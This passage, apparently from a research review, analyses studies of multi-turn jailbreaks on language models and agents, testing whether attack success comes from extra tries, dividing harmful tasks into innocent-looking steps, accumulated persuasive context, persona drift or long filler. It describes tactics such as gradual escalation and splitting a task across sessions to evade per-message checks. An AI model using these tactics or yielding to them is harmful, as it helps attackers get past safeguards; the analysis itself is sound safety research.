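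In the first five rows, between five and about ten tries would explain the entire rise. Ten tries would explain GPT-5.4's ninefold increase, which Cisco singles out. The five Claude models, taken as a group, also fit this explanation. Their single-prompt rates range from 2.19% to 3.64%. Five tries would raise these to between 10% and 17%, and the models' multi-turn rates fall within that range, from 11.16% for Opus 4.5 to 16.20% for Opus 4.6.

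These results appear to support the retry explanation, except for those on Amazon's Nova models. Ten tries can't do worse than one, but a whole multi-turn attack on Nova Micro succeeded less than half as often as a single prompt. The single prompts must therefore have been stronger, at least against these models. Conley and Chang say their team chose them partly for their high success rates. Many turns in a multi-turn attack also aren't tries, because an attacker who escalates gradually starts with requests that no model would refuse.

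If the two test sets differed in strength for Nova, they probably differed for the other models too, so the good fit in the first five rows may be partly luck. The baseline is also imprecise. For GPT-5.4, it ranges from 13% to 24% depending on the number of turns assumed, and sampling error in the single-prompt rate alone could put the ten-try figure anywhere from about 19% to 30%. Cisco's results are therefore compatible with a model that never changes during an attack, but they don't show that the model stayed the same.

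The earlier study gives a slightly better test, because its conversation length is known. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Single prompts succeeded 13.11% of the time on average, and multi-turn attacks 64.21%. Ten tries, each as likely to succeed as a single prompt, would match or exceed the multi-turn rate for four models, including DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-OSS-20b. For the other four, the multi-turn rate was higher, by about 1 percentage point for Mistral Large-2 and 12 for Qwen3-32B. Five tries would fall short for every model except Google's small Gemma 3. Luck alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the results for several models, though here too the single prompts and the conversations came from different sets. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, both wrote the attacker's messages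 and judged the replies.

Chang and colleagues noted that an attacker could send the same prompt again until it worked, and they proposed a future experiment that would send each single prompt three and five times. The 2026 study still counted each single prompt as one attempt.

### Larger budgets and better guesses

In *MT-JailBench* (2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested the effect of the attacker's budget by changing it while keeping the attack methods the same. They ran five published multi-turn methods against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using 159 harmful requests. Each method first ran with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. It then ran with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. The success rate was the share of requests for which the method succeeded.

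Success rates for three of the methods fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. Against GPT-5, one fell from 81.1% to 45.9% and another from 56.6% to 31.8%. All three methods rely on backing up, restarting or switching approach after a failure, so much of their reported success came from searching longer.

The other two methods lost much less. Crescendo, which escalates gradually from harmless requests, never lost more than about 3 points and sometimes gained a little. A method based on small initial concessions lost at most 7.5 points. These results count against the view that long attacks work only because they allow more tries. They don't settle the question, because ten exchanges still leave room for several tries, and the experiment didn't test ten separate prompts, each sent to a model with an empty context.

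The choice of judge made at least as much difference. Each method came with its own language model or scoring rule to decide whether a reply counted as a success. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, the success rate of the small-concessions method against GPT-4o dropped from 86.8% to 17.6%. If a judge scores every reply, long attacks are especially likely to be wrongly counted as successes, because the retry formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies would count about 18% of harmless ten-reply conversations as successes.

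With the smaller budget and all three judges, Crescendo came first on three of the four models, with success rates from 18.3% on GPT-5 to 67.3% on GPT-4o. In Cisco's 2026 results, by contrast, gradual escalation had the lowest success rate of five strategies, at 20.04%, compared with 29.89% for role-play. Evidently, we can infer little from a strategy's name about how well a particular attacker carries it out.

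The two best methods in *MT-JailBench* both write each message after reading the target's previous replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why they do well. An attacker who learns in this way has a rising probability of success, so the baseline becomes:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose an attacker improves the message with each of five tries, so that the probability of success rises from 2% to 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. The attacker then succeeds at least once in about 27% of conversations, compared with about 10% if every try stays at 2%. A plot of success by turn would look as if the model were becoming more suggestible, but the last message would work just as well if it were sent first.

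This kind of learning doesn't require a long conversation with the target, because only the attacker has to keep track of failed attempts. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes an older method, PAIR, in which one model uses the target's replies to keep refining a jailbreak prompt and succeeds in about twenty queries.

The fairest comparison would use the same search for single messages and for conversations. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) comes close, with methods that query the target model as they search, some for single messages and some for conversations. Across three tasks and five target models, neither form was consistently better, and the result depended on the task and the model. The conversation searches always found failures in later turns that the single-message search had missed. This matters to a tester who wants to find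 every weakness, but it is weak evidence that models generally become more compliant as a conversation goes on.

### Why dividing a task works on an unchanged agent

Banks in the United States have to report cash deposits above $10,000. A customer who splits $30,000 into four deposits of $7,500 avoids a report if the clerk checks each deposit separately. This works because each deposit is below the threshold, not because the clerk becomes more lenient between the first and the fourth.

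The same thing can happen with a check that reads one message at a time, whether it is a separate filter or the model's own tendency to refuse requests that look harmful. An attacker can avoid triggering the check by dividing a task into parts that each fall below its threshold. According to the PAIR description, scoring a single prompt can't capture intent that someone has split across turns or planted in material the model retrieves.

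Suppose an agent refuses a forbidden task 97% of the time when asked outright, but carries out each of four innocent-looking parts 95% of the time, regardless of what came before. An attacker who requests the parts separately gets all four done in about 81% of conversations (0.95⁴), compared with 3% for the outright request. The earlier turns don't make the agent more compliant, because it would respond to each part the same way without them.

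Completing a divided task is in one respect the opposite of being suggestible. A suggestible agent is influenced too much by its context, whereas an agent that completes a divided task gives too little weight to the earlier parts in its context. A careful reader would notice by the third request where the series was heading. The attacker can even prevent the agent from noticing by spreading the parts over separate sessions, so that no context ever contains the whole task.

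Dividing a task is more useful to an attacker when the model has tools. A person has to put a chatbot's partial answers together, but an agent's partial actions may combine without that work, because each leaves a file, a message or a changed setting that the next can use. Many of these actions are routine, such as a browser agent copying text from one page to another. The last step of BioShocking was this kind of copying, and it was harmful only because of what the text was and whom it belonged to.

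### Divided tasks given to agents with tools

In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), Talokar, Tarun and colleagues at EPFL in Switzerland and elsewhere apply this idea in STING, an automated tester for agents that use tools. One model invents an innocent-seeming user and divides a harmful task into steps. A second model plays that user and works through the steps in conversation with the agent, rephrasing when the agent refuses or misunderstands. Two more models check each reply, one for refusals and one for whether the step is complete.

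The tasks come from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful jobs for agents. The 176 test cases consist of 44 tasks, each worded four ways. Written checks score how much of each task the agent completed, from 0 to 100. For comparison, Talokar and colleagues gave the agents the original AgentHarm prompts, each asking for the whole task in one message. They also adapted X-Teaming, a multi-turn method designed for chatbots.

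| Agent | One prompt | X-Teaming, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 27.0 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 15.1 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 13.8 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 5.0 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

Completion roughly doubled for three of the five agents. However, each STING score is the best result from up to ten plans of up to ten turns each, compared with the result of a single prompt. The researchers did not test repeating or rewording the single prompt ten times, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dividing the task and how much from the extra attempts.

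The difference between five and ten plans gives a rough idea of how much retrying contributes. Each plan starts a new conversation, so the later plans gain nothing from context built up in the earlier ones. The last five plans add 3 to 5 points for every agent. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, that is about half or more of the total gain over a single prompt, and retrying could plausibly explain most of that gain. For Qwen3-Next, the first five plans account for nearly 33 of the 38 points gained, so dividing the task may explain more of the increase.

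X-Teaming's results support the same conclusion. It also used several plans and many turns, but it scored lower than one blunt prompt, so more messages are evidently not enough. The difference seems to be that STING divides the job into actions that an agent can carry out, while X-Teaming aims to get a chatbot to write something. Qwen3-Next scored 79.2 on harmless AgentHarm tasks given in one prompt, and with STING's divided plans it completed harmful tasks almost as fully. GPT-5.1 scored 77.8 on the harmless tasks but only 34.1 under STING, so dividing the task was far from equally effective on all models.

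A filter that examined each user message separately lowered Qwen3-Next's STING score by only 3.8% in English, as one would expect if the separate messages contained little to detect.

Talokar and colleagues repeated the test on three of the agents in Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. Scores were broadly similar across languages, and the less common languages weren't consistently easier to attack, although earlier research on chatbots had found weaker safeguards in languages with less training data. Gemini 3 Flash complied somewhat sooner in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next took longer to comply in Hindi and Telugu. The researchers attribute Qwen3-Next's delay mainly to clumsy tool use, so it may not reflect better judgement.

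### Results that tries and division do not explain

The commitment experiments in the previous section are the hardest for this view to explain. Compliance rose sharply even though the user asked for the objectionable insult only once, with no earlier refusal to learn from, and the milder insult that came first wasn't a component of the harsher one.

Evidence from longer conversations is harder to interpret. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks with one attempt each, and finds that multi-turn attacks succeed more often and that the gap widens with the number of turns. In the harm categories where single prompts did worst, extending the attack to six turns raised success by up to 44.8%. But the researchers had grouped their conversations by the number of turns needed for a successful jailbreak, so the attacks in the six-turn group had already worked in six turns.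 An automatic generator wrote the single prompts from the same harmful aims. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing proven attacks with untested ones.

Other researchers have kept the content the same and changed only its arrangement. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that multi-turn attacks can be compressed into single prompts, which suggests that separate turns aren't essential. Accumulated text could still have an effect, because the compressed prompt may contain the same text. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that the same content could produce different outcomes depending on whether it was sent in one message or several, and that protection against either form didn't guarantee protection against the other.

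*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) tested the effect of division alone. The researchers had split harmful requests into smaller questions and asked them over several turns, and they then put all the questions into one message. The model still answered some of them, but GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the results as much less harmful. The researchers concluded that division alone couldn't explain the danger of the multi-turn version.

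That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the division account also predicts a drop in harmfulness when the parts are put into one message. Dividing a task works by keeping the model from seeing all the parts before it answers any, and a single message shows them all at once. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have sent each small question to a fresh copy of the model and joined the answers afterwards. If the joined answers were as harmful as the ones from the conversation, the model's memory of the earlier turns would have added nothing.

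## Whether the earlier conversation or the latest message does the work

BioShocking lacked a comparison that kept the final request fixed. The same comparison would separate the two explanations, if researchers sent the request once per run and varied the kind of text before it. Suppose the request is to email a customer list to an outside address. The agent would receive it after one of four histories:

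- no earlier text
- neutral text, such as routine tool results
- persuasive text of the same length, such as claims that the company has relaxed its rules
- persuasive text of the same length that includes replies in which the agent grants smaller requests

If p is the share of runs in which the agent sends the list, the total effect of the last history splits into three parts:

p(concessions) − p(none) = [p(neutral) − p(none)] + [p(persuasive) − p(neutral)] + [p(concessions) − p(persuasive)]

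The brackets give the effects of length, persuasion and earlier concessions. If long attacks succeed only because the attacker gets more tries or finds better wording, all three effects are zero, because every run makes the final request once and in the same words. If accumulated text makes the agent more compliant, the effect of persuasion or of earlier concessions is positive.

The final request has to contain the whole forbidden task, or the attacker could still gain by splitting it across messages. Researchers also have to choose the conversation histories before they know which ones work.

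The closest studies each leave out at least one of the four histories. They suggest that earlier text affects the answer to a fixed request, and that its content matters more than the number of turns. They don't show how much of this effect an attacker could get from a single well-written message.

### The closest comparisons

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) sent four models the same harmful requests in three ways. They asked directly, repeated the request with slight rewording after each refusal, or led up to it gradually from harmless related topics. Repetition and the gradual approach produced conversations of comparable length.

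The second column below is a baseline calculated from their direct rates. It shows how often two independent tries would succeed at least once.

| Model | Direct request | Baseline, 2 tries | Repeated requests | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 56% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 68% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 23% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 10% | 9% | 44% |

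Repeating the request raised the success rate by less than a single extra independent try would have. Some requests may have had almost no chance of succeeding however often the attacker repeated them, or the refusals already in the context may have made further refusals more likely. Either way, extra tries explain very little of the success of gradual escalation, which had a success rate 35 to 59 percentage points higher than repetition.

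That gap still doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion, because the conversations with repeated requests were full of refusals and those with gradual escalation were full of cooperative answers. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of related text with the effects of earlier agreement and earlier refusal. A neutral conversation of the same length would have helped to separate these effects.

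In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and changed the order of the earlier questions. Some conversations moved steadily from mild to more harmful questions, some stayed mild throughout, and some mixed levels of harm at random. The earlier questions came from a different dataset from the final ones, so they were probably not parts of the final task.

On Llama 3, steady escalation succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for mild questions and 48% for the random order. But on two versions of Vicuna, an early open model, mild questions succeeded as often as escalation (96% on one version and 100% on the other), while the random order succeeded 24% and 28% of the time. On Mistral, the random order and escalation both succeeded 100% of the time.

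Li and colleagues overlook these ties when they describe escalation as the strongest schedule on all seven models. Their more cautious conclusion, that the organization of a conversation has an effect beyond that of its length, holds up better. For Vicuna, a friendly exchange without any escalation seems to have been enough, much as a vague offer of help raised compliance in the experiments by Meincke and colleagues. Both of Li and colleagues' experiments used only models from 2024 or earlier.

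Wei, Lee and Erichson (*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, 2026) started with attacks that had already succeeded. They deleted the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation where the model wrote new replies. They define the effective horizon as the smallest number of final messages that recovered the original result, within a small tolerance.

On average, about half of an attack's messages were enough for it to succeed. For two-message attacks, the averages imply that the last message alone sufficed in 54% of cases for one attack method and 64% for the other. In those cases, the model didn't need to see the first exchange, though the attacker may have needed it to find the last message. Five-message attacks required an average of 2.6 messages, which might suggest that some history was usually necessary.

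But chance could produce the same average. Each shortened version is a fresh attempt, so a longer version may work simply because it is another attempt. Suppose history made no difference and every replay had a one-in-three chance of success. A researcher who tried the last message, then the last two, and so on, and recorded all five whenever nothing shorter worked, would also get an average of 2.6. To find the effect of history, they would have to run every length many times and compare the success rates.

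### A persistent user over a hundred messages

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed conversations for much longer than most researchers do. They tested three open-weight models on two requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Another model, Llama Guard 4, classified every reply as safe or unsafe.

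For short conversations, Salmani and Lewis built ten complete trees for each model and request. In each tree, the model wrote two different replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and both sides kept branching this way. Depth counts the messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply. At that depth, a tree contained 2,048 separate conversations.

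They couldn't continue the trees much further because the number of branches doubles at every step. To reach depth 101 (the model's 51st reply), they instead ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
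| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In one Llama tree for the medical request, the share fell from nearly all replies at the start to about 45% at depth 11. The decline generally began around depth 3 or 4, about the model's second reply. Averaged over the six rows, safety fell by 47 percentage points between the first and sixth replies and by another 19 over the next 45 replies.

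Having more chances to give an unsafe reply can't alone explain this fall. Salmani and Lewis measured the share of safe replies at each depth, not the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply. If each reply had the same chance of being unsafe, the share of safe replies would stay flat as conversations got longer. The starting figures are rough, though, because each row has only 20 first replies, two from each of ten trees.

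The final message was not fixed, and the simulated user read every reply before writing the next message, so the model's replies may have become less safe because the attacker improved rather than because of the earlier conversation. Salmani and Lewis tried to rule this out by also classifying the user's messages. The share of safe user messages generally rose over the long conversations and stayed near or above 50% much of the time after depths 30 to 40, while the model's replies kept getting less safe.

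This makes blunter demands an unlikely cause of the decline, but subtler ones are still possible. Salmani and Lewis point out that a message can pass the classifier and still advance the harmful aim indirectly, so they don't claim that accumulated context is the sole cause. They also warn that an increasingly hostile conversation may influence a classifier that reads all of it, which could then label the same reply safe at depth 5 and unsafe at depth 95.

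Sending the late messages to fresh copies of the model would show whether the messages themselves had become more effective, provided they still made sense without the earlier conversation.

### Drift when nobody is attacking

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) notes that much of the research on changes in models' behaviour uses attacks to provoke them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) also studied ordinary conversations. They used a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to measure persona drift, the model's movement away from its trained assistant character.

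They first instructed three open-weight models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions per role, which gave 1,200 answers for each. The researchers kept the answers that were sufficiently in character and averaged the activations for each role. They also collected 1,200 answers from the model as its normal self. The axis is the difference between two averages:

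axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation over the roles

Projecting the activations of a new reply onto this axis gives a single number, which is high when the model is close to its usual assistant character. The axis also has some causal influence. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations towards the assistant end, the models gave fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that assigned them a persona. They turn this into a defence called activation capping, which limits movement away from that end.

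The test for drift used other language models as simulated users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each kind. The tested models drifted only slightly when the subject was coding or writing, but much further when a user discussed emotional problems in a therapy-like setting or questioned the model about AI and its own awareness. All three tested models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

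Length alone can't explain the difference, since coding conversations had the same limit of 15 turns. This is mildly reassuring about agents, because much of their work is bounded, technical tasks like the ones that produced little drift. But these conversations were chats without tools, and nobody was trying to manipulate the model.

Lu and colleagues then tested how well the latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis. They converted about 15,000 messages into lists of numbers representing their meaning and fitted a regression. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

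These figures can both be correct. The latest message can largely determine where the model is without explaining much of how it got there, because that change depends on both the latest message and the one before it, and successive messages in a conversation are usually similar.

A simple calculation shows how both figures can hold. Suppose the model's position depends only on the latest message, plus random variation that is unrelated from turn to turn. Let R² be the share of the position that the message explains, and let ρ be the correlation between the positions predicted from successive messages. The share of the change that the latest message explains is then:

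R²(1 − ρ)² / [2R²(1 − ρ) + 2(1 − R²)]

With R² at 0.65 and ρ at 0.55, this comes to 0.10. Both of Lu and colleagues' results could therefore occur even if earlier turns had no direct effect on the model, so the weak prediction of change is not evidence that the model carries something over from those turns.

The latest message strongly predicts the model's position, but the earlier conversation may still have an effect. As Lu and colleagues note, the user's message itself depends on the conversation. Someone may mention a bad week, receive a sympathetic reply, and only then disclose something much more painful. That last message might predict the model's position very well, yet the person would not have written it without the earlier exchange. Messages also vary with the kind of conversation they appear in. A request for a testing checklist probably follows several turns about code, so its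 apparent effect includes whatever those turns contributed.

Another of their experiments comes closer to the fixed-request test. In the first of two turns, the model received a role and answered an unrelated opening question. In the second, it received a harmful question. The researchers tested every combination of 275 roles, 10 opening questions and 440 harmful questions, about 1.2 million in all.

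The further a model had moved from the assistant end in the first turn, the more often it gave harmful answers in the second. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave any. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models, so the first-turn position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

The harmful questions were the same in every condition, so their wording can't explain the difference, and the earlier text did affect the answers. However, the role instruction probably remained in the context during the second turn, so the model was still being told to play a character. The experiment shows the effect of a standing instruction, but doesn't test whether many small inputs add up. The choice of character also mattered, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" although both were about equally far from the assistant.

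### The same reply after different histories

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) kept the model's final reply the same, instead of the user's final request, and varied how many of the preceding exchanges the model could read. They took the final harmful reply from each of five successful attacks using Crescendo, the gradual method discussed earlier, and fed it back into Llama 3 8B and a version of that model with extra safety training.

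A classifier then examined the model's activations for each token of the reply. The researchers had trained it on single-turn examples of harmful and harmless text, and it told the two apart more than 99% of the time. As they restored more of the conversation, the classifier labelled fewer tokens of the same reply as harmful. The largest drop usually came when they restored just one earlier exchange.

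The researchers tested which part of the history mattered in two ways. When they put the whole conversation into a single user message, the results were nearly identical, so it made almost no difference whether the text appeared as the model's words or the user's. When they blocked the model's earlier replies from influencing the final one, the harmful share rose in some conversations but hardly changed in others. Earlier concessions therefore seem to matter in some attacks, while in others the user's messages have most of the effect.

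This is only indirect evidence about compliance. The researchers supplied the harmful reply, so they measured how the model represented it, not how likely the model was to write it. Crescendo's messages also refer back to earlier replies, so removing the history changes what the last message means. The fixed-request test is designed to avoid this problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the classifier may have detected some difference other than harmfulness.

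A harmless opening seems to have little effect on which layer determines whether a model follows a prompt injection. In *patching*, researchers copy activations from one run into another and check whether the outcome changes. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) applies this to Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. When an ordinary customer-support question came before the injection, patching layer 24 changed the outcome in 87.1% of cases, close to the peak of 91.7% for injections in a single message.

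The model complied in 62 of the 360 two-turn conversations. This doesn't show whether the opening question made compliance more or less likely, because the injections in these conversations used softer wording.

### Length without persuasion

A long history might weaken a refusal simply because the model loses track of its instructions. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on agents by adding filler before or after the request in tasks from AgentHarm, which Talokar and colleagues also used for divided tasks. The filler was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks, and was up to 200,000 tokens long in most tests.

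With random filler after the request, the refusal rate of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or by half according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks throughout, though the filler in its tests may have been too short to show what happens at the longest lengths. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate filler and more often near its context limit.

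So text that argues for nothing can change refusals in either direction, and researchers need to run the neutral control on each model separately.

Models that refused less often did not always complete more harmful tasks. Grok 4 Fast also lost the ability to do harmless tasks, scoring zero on them at 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals had causes other than safety training.

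Harmless tasks can therefore help tell the two effects apart. An agent that has lost track of its instructions should do worse at harmless and harmful tasks alike, while one that the text has persuaded should carry out harmless tasks as well as before and refuse fewer harmful ones. Performance fell more slowly when the filler came before the request, where an agent's history would normally be.

Length probably doesn't explain the early decline in Salmani and Lewis's conversations. Six replies and the messages between them probably total only a few thousand tokens, whereas most of the changes that Hadeliya and colleagues found appeared beyond 10,000. By the 51st reply, length could well have contributed. But the two studies used different models, and a smaller model may decline at shorter lengths.

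### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that an agent's drift from its original behaviour settles at a stable level, rather than growing equally with every turn until that behaviour is lost. They compared three open models with GPT-4.1, their reference for good behaviour. At each turn t, they measured the divergence Dₜ between each open model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's. Dₜ is zero when the probabilities are identical.

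In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while the user asked for changes that increasingly conflicted with them. In another, the models played customers of shops and airlines. Divergence fluctuated in both tasks but did not grow steadily. For the rewriting task, the researchers fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

When b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. The change is zero at D* = −a/b, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as the equilibrium. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which puts the equilibrium at about 20.4.

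A negative slope can occur without anything pulling the model back. If divergence varied at random around a fixed average, an unusually high value would normally be followed by a lower one, and b would be about −1. The slope for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05, which suggests that little carried over from one turn to the next. That still counts against steady accumulation, at least over the eight turns of this task. The estimates are very rough because eight turns give only seven changes to fit.

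The choice of reference model also limits the result. GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the model under test, so the divergence between them would not increase if both became more compliant by a similar amount. Dongre and colleagues did not test safety. In the rewriting task, a model that follows the user's newer instructions may be behaving correctly.

Reminders of the original goal during the conversation lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% in the customer task. In the rewriting task, they lowered the estimated equilibrium for the smaller Llama model, but the estimate for the 70B model rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. Reminders may help an agent that has drifted from its task, but these results are weak evidence that they would make an agent refuse again after giving in.

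Drift can also level off at a dangerous point. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, drift slowed considerably after the sixth reply, but by the 51st, more than half of the replies were unsafe for every model and request.

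## Whether a change of stated opinion changes actions

Most of the experiments described so far, including Salmani and Lewis's count of unsafe replies, scored what a model wrote, but an agent does damage through tool calls. A model that gives up an opinion in conversation might go on acting as before, or it might act differently without stating a different view. This matters in practice because testing actions is harder than testing opinions. It requires working tools and many runs of a whole task.

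Two research groups have measured both, and their results suggest that the link between opinions and actions is loose.

### The same question before and after ten rounds

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues had a model answer a question, do something that filled its context, then answer the same question again. The conversational tests used 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas, each run with three random seeds. The safety queries were requests that one model accepted and another refused, and the dilemmas were also ones on which the models disagreed.

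In the debates, two models from different families argued opposite sides for ten rounds. In the persuasion tests, one model tried to change the other's mind with one of five techniques: facts, values, social norms, empathy or the endorsement of respected people. Afterwards, the researchers recorded which of two statements the model preferred. To measure actions, they asked the model what it would do in a concrete situation, or gave it simulated tools and let it act. GPT-5-mini judged which side the action supported.

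The table shows how often the second answer or action differed from the original one.

| Model | Answers, debate | Actions, debate | Answers, persuasion with facts | Actions, persuasion with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

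GPT-5's stated opinions are more than twice as changeable as Claude Sonnet 4's, but the two models' actions are almost equally changeable. A company that chose Claude for its steadier opinions would have seen very little improvement in the agent's behavior.

The technique also mattered only for answers. Depending on how the other model argued, GPT-5 changed 55% to 73% of its answers and 40% to 44% of its actions. A statistical test on GPT-5 and Claude found a clear effect of technique on answers (p = 0.004) and none on actions (p = 0.98).

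Geng and colleagues say that changes in stated belief are often reflected in behaviour. Their totals don't establish this, because the changed answers and the changed actions may belong to different questions. After the debates, GPT-5 could have changed both its answer and its action on anywhere from none to 40.6% of the questions. After persuasion with facts, it must have changed both on at least 16% (72.7 + 43.3 − 100), but the figure would be about 31% even if answers and actions were unrelated. A breakdown by question would show how often they changed together.

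The percentages also count changes in either direction. Claude often refused the safety queries, and the paper notes that this made it more likely to convince the other model that a query was harmful. In some cases, GPT-5 therefore probably switched from accepting a request to refusing it, which would not help an attacker.

When GPT-5 and Claude faced between two and ten rounds of persuasion, most of the change in their answers came early, but their actions kept changing as the rounds went on. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that 82.5% of the belief changes in Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, occurred at the first persuasive turn. If actions do lag behind answers, a team that stopped testing once the answers had settled would miss later changes in the agent's actions.

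### What counted as an action

Some of these actions are close to opinions. In the paper's example of a moral dilemma, a street-art group wants to hold a loud performance without all its permits. The opinion question is whether the city should allow it, and the action question is what the model would decide in the role of a city official. The model's decision has no consequences, so this is arguably the same opinion question in a different form.

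The two questions also offer different numbers of options, with two statements in the opinion question and three courses in the action question: allow the performance, scale it down or stop it. In the example, the model approved the event under a long list of conditions, including noise limits and a fixed finishing time. The judge had to assign this answer to one side and classed it as support for the performance. If the model had added a few more conditions, the judge might have chosen the other side, and the study would have recorded a change of behaviour.

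The example with tools is a better test, but its result is harder to interpret. An agent at a border checkpoint could list applications, inspect them and approve or deny entry. It denied an applicant whose record showed missing documents, and the judge took this as support for stricter immigration controls. An official with no view on immigration would probably have denied entry too.

An agent's tool choices can show its preferences when the task leaves the choice open, as when an agent with a view on veganism picks a restaurant. When the agent has a rule to follow, the choice mostly shows whether it follows rules.

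### How much would have changed anyway

A model can give different answers to the same question with nothing added to its context, because its outputs are partly random. Suppose it picks one of two options with probability q each time, whatever it has read. The chance that two independent answers differ is:

2q(1 − q)

At q = 0.9, answers differ 18% of the time. At q = 0.72, they differ about 40% of the time, which is close to the action figures for GPT-5 and Claude. At q = 0.5, they differ 50% of the time, which is the maximum. So a model that leaned only moderately to one side could produce the 40% result without anyone influencing it. Questions on which models disagree are likely to include many such close calls.

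Geng and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to ask the same question twice with no debate in between. They test whether the changes after reading were statistically significant, but they compare them with a change rate of zero, which any model with some randomness in its answers will exceed.

Chance can't explain all of the changes. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers under persuasion with facts, far above the 50% that random answers could produce, so something in the conversation must have pushed it towards the other side. Changed actions also became more common over the rounds, which counts against a fixed background rate, though a longer context might make a model's choices more erratic.

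The experiments without persuasion are a better guide to the background rate. Six models answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading one of 14 political books, documents and speeches, each up to 80,000 words long. In another condition, they researched the same works on the web, which left mostly short excerpts and summaries in their context.

| Model | Answers, reading | Answers, research | Actions, reading | Actions, research |
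|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

Every model changed fewer answers after research than after reading. For most models, the rate of changed actions was about the same whether they had read a whole book or a few excerpts. This would be expected if many of these actions would have varied from run to run anyway. Such variation alone could explain GPT-5's 10% rate if the agent made the same choice about 95% of the time.

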